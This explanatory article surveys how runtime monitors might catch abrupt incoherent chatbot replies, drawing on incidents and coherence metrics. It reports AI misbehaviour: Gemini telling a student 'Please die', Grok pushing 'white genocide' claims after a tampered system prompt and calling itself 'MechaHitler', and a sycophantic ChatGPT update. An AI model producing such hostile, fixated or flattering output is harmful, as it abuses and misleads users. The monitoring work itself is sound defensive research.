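# Detecting abrupt incoherent turns in chatbot conversations before delivery

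## What an abrupt incoherent turn is and where a monitor can catch it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok answers a message by running a large language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. Most of its replies are fluent and relevant, but occasionally one breaks completely from the conversation, for example with a meaningless string of words, a lecture on a subject nobody raised, a switch to another language, or an insult.

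A turn is one message in a conversation, from the user or the model. An *abrupt incoherent turn* is a model turn that breaks sharply with the conversation in sense, topic, language, register or stance without prompting from the user. Register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as formal, technical or chatty. Stance is the attitude a speaker expresses towards a claim, a topic or the person addressed. Coherence is how well sentences or turns connect in meaning and reference, and computational linguists had ways to measure it long before chatbots were widely used. The practical question is whether such measures can be used in a *runtime monitor*, a program that scores a reply during or just after generation and can hold it back before the user reads it.

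The definition excludes purely factual errors. In 2024 reporters found Google's AI recommending that people eat "at least one small rock per day" for vitamins and minerals. That advice is wrong and possibly dangerous, but it answers the question in a suitable tone and would score well on a coherence measure.

### Four cases

On the afternoon of 20 February 2024, Pacific time, ChatGPT began to return nonsense. Griffin (2024), in *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users*, collected examples from Reddit users. The question "What is a computer?" drew paragraphs containing phrases like "a web of art for the country, a mouse of science". A chat about jazz records ended in exclamations of "Happy listening!" Other replies mixed Spanish into English, used Latin or contained invented words. At 3:40 p.m. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, posted that it was aware of the problem.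 Seven minutes later it announced that it had identified the cause, according to VentureBeat (2024). The all-clear came about seven and a half hours after the first notice. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced the fault to an optimisation that had introduced a bug. Inference kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics processors, gave incorrect results on certain hardware configurations. The model represents words as numbers, and these errors made it pick slightly wrong ones.

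The Gemini case of November 2024 involved one user, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan who was using Google's chatbot for homework on the challenges facing ageing adults. CBS News's *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* gives the full text of the chatbot's reply, which included "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed" and ended with "Please die. Please." The Australian magazine Information Age reported that Reddy's sister posted screenshots on Reddit with a link to the conversation, so other people could read what had come before. Google gave no technical cause. It told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that this was an example, and it told Information Age that the incident appeared to be isolated. Some Reddit users suspected that Reddy had manipulated the chatbot. Reddy denied it, and Google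 did not answer CBS News's questions about whether a user could provoke such a reply.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers publicly on the social network X when users tag it. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it answered unrelated questions with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the words "is this true?" and Grok replied about the same subject, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). Users noticed at once because the replies were public, and the broadcaster CNBC reproduced the behaviour. xAI said that someone had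 made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message. It gave this explanation nearly two days after the change.

Grok failed again in August 2026, in a quite different way. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) dates the earliest reports, which involved a version called Grok Lite, to 19 August and notes that there were no similar reports from Grok accounts on X. One user asked for a PDF and received paragraphs that began "match it without and your they and two for planets". Another typed only "balls" and received an answer that began "app scale designs with that and to your horse choose batch". Users complained on Reddit and to the news site TechCrunch, which could not reproduce the fault.

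The stated cause of the August failure deserves little weight. The American Bazaar attributes the post calling the gibberish a "rare temporary generation glitch" to the company. Gizmodo identifies it as the Grok account's reply to a complaining user, and adds that asking a chatbot why it is malfunctioning "is like asking a dog to do math". The post also said that xAI's status page showed no incidents and that a fresh chat would usually clear the problem, though some users still got gibberish after refreshing the page. The OECD's incident database entry, *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users*, lists the fault as resolved, but its summary is machine-written.

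In all four cases the first public alarm came from users.

### Types of break

The cases show four types of break: broken language, fluent text that is off topic, the wrong language or register, and fluent hostility. One reply can pass through several of them.

ChatGPT's fault and Grok's gibberish both count as broken language, but they differ in grammar. ChatGPT advised a cook to "Forsake the new fruition morsel in your beloved cookery", which is a well-formed English imperative with an absurd choice of words. Grok's "people stable stage right professional on steel" has no sentence structure at all. A grammar checker would catch Grok's string but might well miss ChatGPT's. Probability is a more promising measure for broken language because both strings are very improbable word by word.

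VentureBeat described Grok's South African replies as coherent and sometimes even nuanced, with statistics on farm murders, but entirely out of context. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes reporters at Wired who noticed that Grok often seemed to stay on topic at first and then veered away. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) describes the same pattern in the HBO exchange, where Grok gave a short relevant answer before the rant. A monitor that judged only the opening sentence would have let that reply through, and one that averaged over the whole text would have scored it higher because of the relevant part.

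In a February 2024 reply reproduced in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind*, ChatGPT promised to be "crystal clear como l'eau", mixing Spanish and French into an English sentence that a reader could still follow. It then invented words ("grape-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type"), made references to the jazz pianist Bill Evans, and finally kept repeating "Happy listening!" The change of language came before the collapse in this reply, so a check for it could have given a few sentences' warning. Such a check would also have to avoid flagging replies to the many users who mix languages themselves and welcome a mixed answer.

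Gemini's message is the hardest of the four for a simple measure to catch, because what changed was its stance towards the user, which went from helpful to murderous in a single step. Every sentence is grammatical, and the message as a whole is consistent and plainly aimed at its reader, so Google's word "non-sensical" describes it badly. The message is also not clearly off topic. Reddy had been asking about ageing and had just raised parentless households in the United States, and phrases about burdens on society are close to the vocabulary of elderly care. Niusha Shafiabady, a computing researcher at the Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the chatbot had failed to answer the question and had produced content "based on the theme of the conversation, which was negative".

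### Different causes behind similar text

OpenAI's bug was a case of faulty computation, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has had similar trouble. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers. Another, a misconfiguration, corrupted the output of several Claude models for four to nine days. The third, a compiler error in the step that selects the most probable candidates for the next word, affected one model for almost two weeks. Users' reports looked at first like normal variation in performance.

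When a changed prompt causes the turn, the model's arithmetic is still sound. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, suggested to 404 Media that someone was adding text about South Africa in front of whatever users sent to Grok. With such text in the prompt, a passage about South Africa is a likely continuation. A monitor that relies on surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives a word in its context, should therefore find Grok's replies ordinary if that context includes the altered prompt. Surprisal should be much higher if the context includes only what the user sees, such as a question about baseball and an answer about farm attacks. This is some reason to leave the operator's instructions out of the calculation, although doing so would cause false alarms whenever an operator has legitimately told the chatbot to bring something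 up.

A chatbot can be made to fixate on a topic by altering its network as well as by prompting it. In 2024 Anthropic built a version of Claude to steer conversations towards the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Platformer, the company's researchers found the internal features that represent the bridge and amplified them. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. A reader could not tell from such an answer whether an instruction or an altered network had caused it.

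Hostile replies also have more than one origin. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) covers a run of antisemitic replies that followed changes xAI had made to Grok. No one has published a similar history for Gemini's message, so it counts as unexplained model behaviour. Grok's gibberish of August 2026 is also unexplained for now. It looks like the product of faulty computation, but that resemblance is the only evidence. The problem may also depend on the input. In October, androidinsider.ru's *Нашли слово, которое ломает ChatGPT на Android* (2026) retold a single X user's account of ChatGPT filling several screens with nonsense when asked to translate one word.

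The causes and symptoms vary so much that there is no reason to expect one signal to catch every case. Word-by-word probability is suited to detecting the gibberish, and comparing topics is suited to detecting the South African replies, but both could miss Gemini's message.

### Abrupt breaks and gradual drift

Conversations also change topic gradually. Suppose a program scores, from 0 to 1, how well each reply fits the few turns before it. A chat that moves from jazz records to turntables, then to wiring, then to electricity prices might score about 0.8 at every step, even though its last turn shares almost nothing with its first. An abrupt break would produce scores more like 0.8, 0.8, 0.1. A threshold on each step's score would flag the break but not the gradual change, which users usually want because they chose most of the topics.

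The same threshold misses harmful drift. If a chatbot becomes slightly more flattering or hostile with each turn, every reply fits the one before. To detect this drift, a monitor has to compare the latest turn with a much earlier one or with a fixed standard of acceptable behaviour.

Users also change direction abruptly. If a user writes "now explain that in Spanish", a monitor that compares the reply only with the earlier conversation will flag a good answer. The definition includes the phrase "without the user having prompted it", so the score has to give the user's latest message a lot of weight.

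Changes between versions of a model are different from abrupt turns within a conversation. Griffin notes that late in 2023 users complained that GPT-4, then the model behind ChatGPT, had become lazy. In the spring of 2025, an update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The typical reply had changed from one week to the next, but each reply could still fit its own conversation, so a monitor for abrupt turns would have had little to flag.

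### How a reply reaches the user

A language model builds its reply one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, which the model handles as a number. At each step the model takes in all the text so far (the system prompt, the conversation and the part of the reply already written) and computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

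*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step. This random draw is called sampling. *T* is the temperature, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more probable. For example, if three candidate tokens have scores of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4% at a temperature of 1, and about 63%, 23% and 14% at a temperature of 2.

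OpenAI's explanation of the February 2024 incident shows that faulty arithmetic caused it, not a temperature set too high, as some people guessed at the time. Their guess was reasonable from the text alone, because both faults make ChatGPT choose tokens that do not belong.

Each token, once drawn, becomes part of the context for the next. The model can continue sensibly after a single odd word, but several in a row make more odd words likely. This feedback would help explain how a reply can start well and become incoherent within a few lines, though a persistent hardware fault would do that by itself. Random sampling is also one reason the same question can produce gibberish for one user and a normal answer for a reporter an hour later.

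Most chat interfaces stream the reply, displaying each piece of text as the model produces it. At an illustrative speed of 50 tokens a second, a 400-token reply takes eight seconds. Users hardly notice the wait if they can start reading at once, but eight seconds of blank screen feels slow. Streaming makes monitoring harder because by the time there is a complete reply to check, the user has seen nearly all of it.

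Some services instead publish each reply all at once. On X, Grok often answers with a post of under 450 characters, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A program could read the whole post before it goes up, adding a short delay that few people would notice.

### Three points where a monitor can act

During generation, a monitor can read the text as the model writes it and stop the model mid-sentence. Only monitoring at this stage can protect the reader of a streamed reply without making them wait for the whole reply. But the monitor has to judge an incomplete reply. The first five words of Grok's reply about the PDF already look wrong, but the first sentence of its reply about HBO looks fine. Stopping also leaves the user with half an answer, unless the service holds back a short stretch of text as a buffer.

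A check on the finished reply can compare its end with its beginning and with the question. If the service has not yet shown the reply, it can discard it and generate another. Gemini's message was so short that such a check would have taken very little time. If the reply has already streamed to the user, the service can only withdraw it. Something similar happened on X in May 2025, when someone deleted many of Grok's replies about South Africa after people had read and copied them.

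The remaining option is to look for patterns in scores across all traffic. This comes too late for the first users affected, but it can reveal a fault that looks like noise in any one conversation. Golbeck noticed that Grok's answers kept making nearly identical points, although chatbot output normally varies. A program that compared replies to unrelated questions could have detected that repetition without any information about South African politics.

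Anthropic's bugs are a still stronger reason to monitor traffic. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse in the last week. The company thanked users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs. Continuously counting suspicious replies for each model and type of hardware might have revealed the rise sooner, provided the damaged replies were bad enough for a monitor to flag. Many may have been only somewhat worse than usual.

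If Google was right that the incident with Gemini's message was specific to one conversation, monitoring overall traffic would not have revealed it, and only a check on that reply could have helped. After the South African episode, xAI promised a round-the-clock team to respond to answers "not caught by automated systems". Like traffic monitoring, such a team is most useful when a fault repeats.

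### Measuring whether a monitor works

Researchers test a monitor on turns that people have labelled good or bad, and count how often its output matches the labels. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Monitor flags the turn | Monitor passes the turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt incoherent turn | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good turn | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

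*Recall* is the share of bad turns that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of good turns that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged turns that are bad, here 90 out of 288, or about 31%. The *base rate* is the share of all turns that are bad, here 1%.

Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, so they don't change when bad turns become rarer or more common, as long as the turns themselves remain of the same kind. Precision is calculated from both rows, so it changes with the base rate. The monitor in the table has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, but more than two thirds of its alarms are false because good turns outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. On an ordinary day, abrupt turns are probably much rarer than 1 in 100.

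The base rate can also jump. At the worst hour of Anthropic's routing error, on 31 August 2025, the fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ, though the misrouted requests may not all have produced visibly bad replies. A monitor that would raise mostly false alarms in a quiet week could raise mostly true ones during an outage, even with the same settings.

Accuracy, the share of all turns that the monitor judges correctly, is nearly useless here. A program that never flagged anything would judge about 99% of the turns in the table correctly but catch none of the bad ones.

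## Scoring how well a reply fits the conversation

A monitor needs a score that drops when a reply does not fit the conversation, so that it can hold that reply back. Linguists and computer scientists have devised many such scores, and most belong to one of four families. Centering theory tracks what a text is about from one sentence to the next. The entity grid records which people and things a text mentions and where they recur. Embedding similarity represents meanings as lists of numbers and compares them. Contextual surprisal measures how much more probable the reply is with the conversation as context than without it.

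Suppose a user writes, "My turntable has a hum." The chatbot answers, "A loose cable can cause a hum," and the user asks, "Is the cable easy to check?" The reply "Unplug the cable and listen for the hum" fits the conversation, while "A glacier feeds the lake" is unrelated to it.

### Centering theory

In *Centering* (1995), Grosz, Weinstein and Joshi argued that some texts seem less coherent than others partly because their pronouns and noun phrases require more inference from the reader. In their theory, each utterance has a ranked list of forward-looking centres (the people and things it mentions) and one backward-looking centre that links it to the previous utterance. In *A Centering Approach to Pronouns* (1987), Brennan, Friedman and Pollard had already turned an early version of the theory into an algorithm to work out what pronouns refer to. The algorithm classifies the transition between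 two sentences by whether attention stays on the same thing or shifts.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since applied the theory to conversations between AI models. Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PINGEVAL*, had pairs of models play cooperative games in which each player held information that the other lacked. To score the coherence of the resulting dialogues, their program takes each turn through four steps:

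1. It parses the turn and lists the noun phrases, with subjects first, then objects, then the rest. This list is *Cf*.
2. It takes the first subject as the preferred centre, *Cp*, or the first object if the turn has no subject.
3. It goes down the previous turn's list and takes the first entry that also occurs in the current turn. This is the backward-looking centre, *Cb*.
4. It classifies the transition from the previous turn according to the table below.

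| Transition | Same *Cb* as in the previous turn? | Is *Cb* also *Cp*? |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Yes | Yes |
| Retain | Yes | No |
| Smooth shift | No | Yes |
| Rough shift | No | No |

If the two turns share no noun phrase, there is no *Cb* and the transition is a rough shift. The coherence score of a dialogue is

*CS* = 3*C* + 2*R* + *SS*

where *C*, *R* and *SS* are the shares of continue, retain and smooth-shift transitions. Rough shifts earn nothing, so the score runs from 0 to 3.

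In the turntable conversation, the chatbot's first answer shares only the hum with the user's complaint, so the hum is its *Cb*. But the subject of the answer is the cable, so the transition is a rough shift (0). The user's question keeps the cable as its subject, and the cable is now also the link to the previous turn, so the next transition is a smooth shift (1). With the fitting reply, the cable is still both the link and the preferred centre, so the last transition is a continue (3) and the conversation scores (0 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1.33. The glacier reply shares nothing with the question, so the last transition is a rough shift and the conversation scores 0.33.

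The score drops as it should, but the chatbot's good first answer also counts as a rough shift because it names a new cause, as helpful answers often do.

The program also makes a cruder mistake on real dialogues. In one game that Eisenstein and colleagues reproduce, one player described a picture of "creamy, long pasta" and the other asked whether the pasta had any green vegetables in it. The program labelled this natural question a rough shift, probably because it compares noun phrases as strings of letters, so "the pasta" doesn't match "creamy long pasta". A better program would match the nouns and work out what each pronoun refers to, but it would need more computation and introduce some new errors.

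Human players of a similar picture game averaged 0.86 on this scale, higher than all but one of the models. Since every transition except a rough shift earns at least one point, this means at least 14% of the human transitions were rough shifts. (An appendix to the paper gives different weights, but under those no dialogue could score below 1.) A monitor that held back a reply at every rough shift would therefore hold back at least one in seven of these competent speakers' turns. The players were talking aloud, often saying "okay" and "um", so written chat might score somewhat higher.

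A reply can score high by repeating a phrase from the previous turn, whether or not the conversation is making progress. In some exchanges from one game, a player asked "Do you know a Pisces?" and the other began by saying that it didn't know a Pisces. Scores also depend on the subject. One model reached 2.41 when talking about chess, where there are a limited number of things to mention, while scores in the picture games were generally below 1, so no single threshold would suit both.

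### The entity grid

Barzilay and Lapata, in *Modeling Local Coherence* (2008), kept centering theory's interest in entities and grammatical roles but left it to a learning algorithm to find out which patterns make a text coherent. Their program turns a text into a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each entity. A cell contains S if the entity is a subject in that sentence, O if it is an object, X if it has some other role, and a dash if it is absent. The turntable conversation, with one sentence per turn, gives this grid:

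| | turntable | hum | cable | glacier | lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's complaint | S | O | – | – | – |
| Chatbot's answer | – | O | S | – | – |
| User's question | – | – | S | – | – |
| Fitting reply | – | X | O | | |
| Intruding reply | – | – | – | S | O |

The last two rows are alternatives, and the glacier and lake columns exist only if the chatbot gives the intruding reply. Reading down a column gives that entity's transitions. The cable's column with the fitting reply reads – S S O, which contains the transitions –S, SS and SO. Four symbols allow sixteen types of two-step transition, and the program calculates the share of each:

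*p*(*t*) = (number of transitions of type *t*) / (number of all transitions)

These sixteen shares form a vector *Φ* that describes the text. The coherence score is a weighted sum, *w* · *Φ*. The algorithm learns the weights *w* from pairs of texts in which one is known to be more coherent than the other.

With the fitting reply, the conversation has three entities and three steps, so there are nine transitions. In three of them (OO, SS and SO), or 33%, the entity is present both before and after the step. With the intruding reply, there are five entities and fifteen transitions, and the entity is present on both sides in only two, or 13%. Weights that reward staying with the same entities would rank the fitting reply higher. The last step, from the user's question to the reply, matters most for a monitor. The cable carries over to the fitting reply, but no entity carries over to the intruding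 one.

A single bad turn after fifty good ones hardly changes the shares for the whole conversation, so a monitor should calculate them over the last few turns only.

Short answers cause problems here, as they do in centering. "Yes, very" is a fine answer to the user's question, but it mentions no entities, so its row of the grid is empty and nothing carries over, just as with the glacier reply. A monitor could tell the two replies apart by counting new entities, since "Yes, very" introduces none.

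Both methods also depend on a parser, which can extract little structure from a string like "match it without and your they and two for planets", part of the gibberish that Grok Lite produced in August 2026. Gemini's threatening message, by contrast, could score well because it kept "you" as the subject in clause after clause, the most coherent pattern under centering theory.

### Embedding similarity

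An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, such that texts with similar meaning have similar numbers. A neural network produces it, usually with several hundred numbers per text. Two embeddings *u* and *v* are compared by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by their vector lengths means that only direction affects the score. A cosine of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

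Suppose an embedding has only three numbers. The user's question about the cable is (1, 2, 0), the fitting reply is (2, 2, 0) and the glacier reply is (0, 1, 3). The cosine between the question and the fitting reply is (2 + 4 + 0)/(√5 × √8) = 0.95, and the cosine between the question and the glacier reply is (0 + 2 + 0)/(√5 × √10) = 0.28.

This method can relate "the pasta" to "creamy long pasta", or even to "noodles", without a parser, because it does not rely on repeated words. But some embedding models give unrelated sentences a cosine near zero and others give them a much higher one, so a cosine of 0.28 means little until someone has measured what ordinary replies score with the same model.

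Programs that divide a text into topics use the same comparison. Marti Hearst's TextTiling algorithm, from the 1990s, measures word overlap between the passages on either side of each gap in a text and looks for valleys in the similarity. If the similarity is *s* at a gap and rises to peaks of *a* on the left and *b* on the right, the depth of the valley is (*a* − *s*) + (*b* − *s*). Similarities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8 give a depth of 1.4. A runtime monitor can compute only the left half of this sum, 0.7 in this example, because the turns on the right do not exist yet. It has to score the reply from that drop, without knowing whether the conversation will continue smoothly in the new direction.

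A long reply also needs more than one embedding, because a relevant opening, like that of Grok's HBO answer, can hide irrelevant text after it. Scoring each sentence separately and keeping the lowest score would reveal the irrelevant text. It would also cause more false alarms, since a long, good reply has many sentences and one of them may well be an aside.

### The user's latest message and the earlier replies

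Instead of comparing a reply with the user's latest message, a monitor could compare it with the chatbot's own earlier replies, assuming that a properly working chatbot stays consistent. This fails when the user changes the subject, because a coherent reply will then differ from the earlier ones.

Suppose the chatbot's earlier answer about the loose cable has the embedding (2, 1, 0), and the user now asks "What feeds the lake?", with the embedding (0, 1, 2), instead of asking about the cable. The glacier reply is then correct, and the cable reply is the incoherent one.

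| User's latest message | Reply | Cosine with latest message | Cosine with earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cable easy to check? | Cable | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Is the cable easy to check? | Glacier | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| What feeds the lake? | Glacier | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| What feeds the lake? | Cable | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Comparing the reply with the earlier answer gives the wrong result in the last two rows. It would hold back the correct reply about the glacier and let through a reply that is stuck on the previous topic. Comparing the reply with the latest message gives the right result in all four cases.

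But many messages, such as "Go on" or "And the other one?", have almost no content of their own. Their embeddings don't indicate what the reply should be about, so the topic has to come from earlier turns. One reasonable design adds the reply's cosine similarities to the latest message and to the earlier turns, weighted by how much content the latest message has. Another embeds the latest message together with the few turns before it. With either design, topic changes that the user wanted can still cause false alarms.

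Another reason not to rely on earlier replies is that they may be wrong. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested three models on 100-turn dialogues in which they had to track something that kept changing, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, although the questions had not become harder. Logical coherence, which Şenol measured by checking adjacent steps of the model's reasoning for contradictions, fell far less. A score for the similarity of the model's repeated attempts at the same turn, which was complete for only one model, rose. An early mistake can become the basis for a long run of consistent replies, and a monitor that rewarded agreement with earlier replies would probably pass them all.

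Şenol also replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the facts so far, and accuracy stayed 0.52 to 0.59 higher. None of the metrics reliably predicted the collapse across models. Predicting it is harder than detecting abrupt turns, since these dialogues may look normal to a reader, but the result limits what can be concluded from a good coherence score.

### Surprisal with and without the conversation

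For a reply of *n* tokens, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, following a conversation *c*, the average surprisal is

*h*(reply | *c*) = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln *p*(*w*ᵢ | *c*, *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁)

A high value means that a language model finds the reply improbable. But some good replies are improbable simply because they contain rare names or technical terms. To remove that effect, one can calculate the surprisal again without the conversation and take the difference:

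*fit* = *h*(reply) − *h*(reply | *c*)

The score equals the logarithm of *p*(reply | *c*)/*p*(reply), divided by *n*, where *c* is the conversation and *n* is the length of the reply. A positive value means the conversation made the reply more probable. A rare word lowers both probabilities, so most of its effect cancels out.

Some invented values show how the difference behaves:

| Reply | Surprisal without conversation | Surprisal with conversation | Fit |
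|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting reply about the cable | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Glacier reply | 3.1 | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| Word salad | 9.0 | 8.9 | 0.1 |
| "I can't help with that." | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The glacier reply and the word salad both have a fit near zero, as they should. So does the stock refusal, which may be appropriate and could appear in almost any conversation. Plain surprisal can identify the word salad, but separating the glacier reply from the refusal requires another check, such as a list of phrases that the chatbot uses legitimately in many conversations.

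Average surprisal also fails to catch repetition. When ChatGPT ended its reply about jazz by writing "Happy listening!" over and over, each repetition made the next more probable, so the reply's average surprisal fell as the loop went on. A simple count of repeated phrases would detect such loops better.

Calculating the fit takes two passes of the reply through a language model, one with the conversation and one without. A smaller model than the one that wrote the reply can do the scoring, which also avoids relying on the generating model's probabilities when that model may be faulty.

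de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, ran a clean test of whether context moves these numbers. They used 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from a psychological study of reading and seven that they wrote with the help of Claude. The two stories in a pair are almost identical and contain the same target sentence, but in one of them an earlier passage conflicts with it. In one pair, a man puts on old faded jeans to go out, which makes sense unless his destination is a formal restaurant. Because the target sentence never changes, any difference in its probability must come from the context.

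In every model tested, the target sentence had a higher perplexity after the conflicting passage. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal, so the two rise and fall together. The conflicts were subtler than anything in the four chatbot incidents, which is encouraging. The same models did much worse when the researchers asked them to rate the stories. For four of the six, the ratings of coherent and incoherent versions differed by less than one point on a seven-point scale.

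However, a monitor has a harder task than this experiment. De Langis and colleagues could compare each sentence with the same sentence in a coherent story. A monitor has only one reply, so it has to judge whether that reply's value is high by comparing it with replies to other questions. A consistent average difference over 25 pairs does not give a false positive rate.

The models were also more sensitive to events that clash with a setting, such as rain in the desert, than to characters who act against an established trait, such as a vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger. Human readers showed no such gap. A model can learn from training that deserts are dry, but it can learn a character's diet only from the story. Much of what matters in a chat likewise comes only from the conversation, such as a detail the user mentioned ten minutes earlier, and surprisal may be weakest at detecting conflicts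 with these details.

### Intruder sentences

The largest tests of coherence measures come from written documents. In *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling*, Shen, Mistica and colleagues (2021) collected more than 170,000 short texts from Wikipedia and CNN, averaging five sentences each. In slightly under half of them, they replaced one sentence with an intruder, a sentence from another document. To make the intruders hard to detect, they took each from one of the ten most similar documents and, where possible, chose sentences that an existing language model had failed to spot. A program had to decide whether each text contained an intruder.

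The table gives the percentage of documents that each method judged correctly.

| Method | Wikipedia, trained on Wikipedia | Wikipedia, trained on CNN | CNN, trained on CNN | CNN, trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "intact" | 57.3 | 57.3 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| Average of word embeddings | 57.3 | 57.3 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| ALBERT-xxLarge, the best model | 81.7 | 66.6 | 96.9 | 89.1 |

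The word-average model did exactly as well as always guessing the more common of the two answers. It averaged the words of the suspect sentence together with those of the document, which removes most of the contrast between them, so this was not a test of cosine similarity.

ALBERT, a language model from before the chatbot era that the researchers fine-tuned for this task, did far better, but its accuracy fell by fifteen points when they trained it on news and tested it on Wikipedia. The drop was larger on an older, easier collection, where the model scored 96.8% on Wikipedia texts when trained on Wikipedia but 53.1%, barely above chance, when trained on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system. A company that trains a coherence model on encyclopedia articles and uses it on customer conversations should expect a similar drop.

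Part of the difficulty lay in the task itself, since people also missed many of the altered documents. Five paid judges read each Wikipedia text and were told not to check facts. Where all five agreed, they called 11 of 1,396 intact documents incoherent (0.8%), mostly because of stray references and web links, and 404 of 581 altered documents (about 70%). Shen and colleagues examined 100 of the altered documents on which the judges had agreed with one another but not with the answer key. In 93 of them, finding the intruder sentence required fact-checking. For example, a paragraph can still read well after one building's height is replaced with another's.

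The 70% and 0.8% figures come only from documents on which the judges were unanimous, so they somewhat overstate how well people do. They still suggest that people rarely see incoherence where there is none, and that most of what they miss is not incoherence in the ordinary sense. Abrupt chatbot turns are usually far more obvious than these intruders, so the 81.7% probably underestimates recall in chat. It is a poor guide to false alarms there, because topics legitimately change much more in chat than in an encyclopedia.

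How researchers train a coherence model matters as much as its size. For years they mostly trained models to prefer an article's original sentence order to a shuffled one. *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling* (Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin, 2021) found that older models with over 90% accuracy on shuffled news did only slightly better than chance on most other tests. One that scored 94% on shuffled text scored 56% on the Wikipedia intruders. The paper's own model, trained on many more and harder examples, reached 93% on the CNN intruders and 72% on the Wikipedia ones. Even these figures come from an easier task than monitoring, because the model picks the better of an intact and an altered version, while a monitor never gets the intact version.

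*Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for Text Incoherence Detection* (Nguyen, Le and McAuley, 2025) repeated the intruder set-up with newer embeddings and four new collections: computer science abstracts, introductions to research papers, news articles and Simple English Wikipedia. This time the program had to rank individual sentences by how suspicious they were. The paper reports the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen intruder gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary sentence, and would be 50% for guessing.

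Plain cosine similarity with the surrounding sentences, with no training on the task, achieved an AUC of 71% to 89%, depending on the collection. A model that Nguyen and colleagues trained to compare each sentence's meaning with that of its neighbours achieved 88% to 92%. The gain was largest on the research introductions, where plain cosine similarity was weakest. Intruder sentences from very similar documents were harder to detect with every method.

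A monitor must raise few false alarms, and under that constraint a measure with an AUC of 89% could miss most intruders. If the scores of intruders and ordinary sentences both followed bell curves of the same width, it would catch about 28% of intruders at a false positive rate of 1%. With an AUC of 92%, it would still catch under 40%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but the calculation shows why AUC alone is not enough to judge whether a measure is usable.

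The same experiments also varied how much context the trained model used. When it could connect a sentence only to the one before and the one after, its AUC was 64% on the abstracts and 59% on the news articles. With a window of six sentences, the AUC rose to 88% and 91%, and connecting whole paragraphs brought no further gain. This suggests comparing a chatbot's reply with several recent turns, not just one. However, half of the useful context in a document comes after the suspect sentence, and a monitor that checks replies before delivery doesn't have that half.

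### Disordered speech in psychiatry

Psychiatrists have used coherence scores on speech, where abrupt breaks can be a symptom of psychosis. In 2015 Gillinder Bedi and colleagues analysed interviews with 34 young people at high risk, five of whom later developed psychosis. Their program calculated the semantic similarity between consecutive phrases and kept the lowest value for each person. Combined with two grammatical measures, that value separated the five from the other 29 without error.

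With five cases, a perfect result can easily be luck. In 2018 Cheryl Corcoran and colleagues trained a similar classifier on 59 people in Los Angeles. It was 83% accurate on that group and 79% accurate on the original 34. Predicting that nobody in the smaller group would develop psychosis would have been more accurate, at 85% (29 of 34). The work supports keeping the lowest similarity instead of the average, since a single sharp break may be enough to indicate a problem. But each prediction drew on a whole interview, and a monitor has to judge a single reply.

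### Swapping replies between turns

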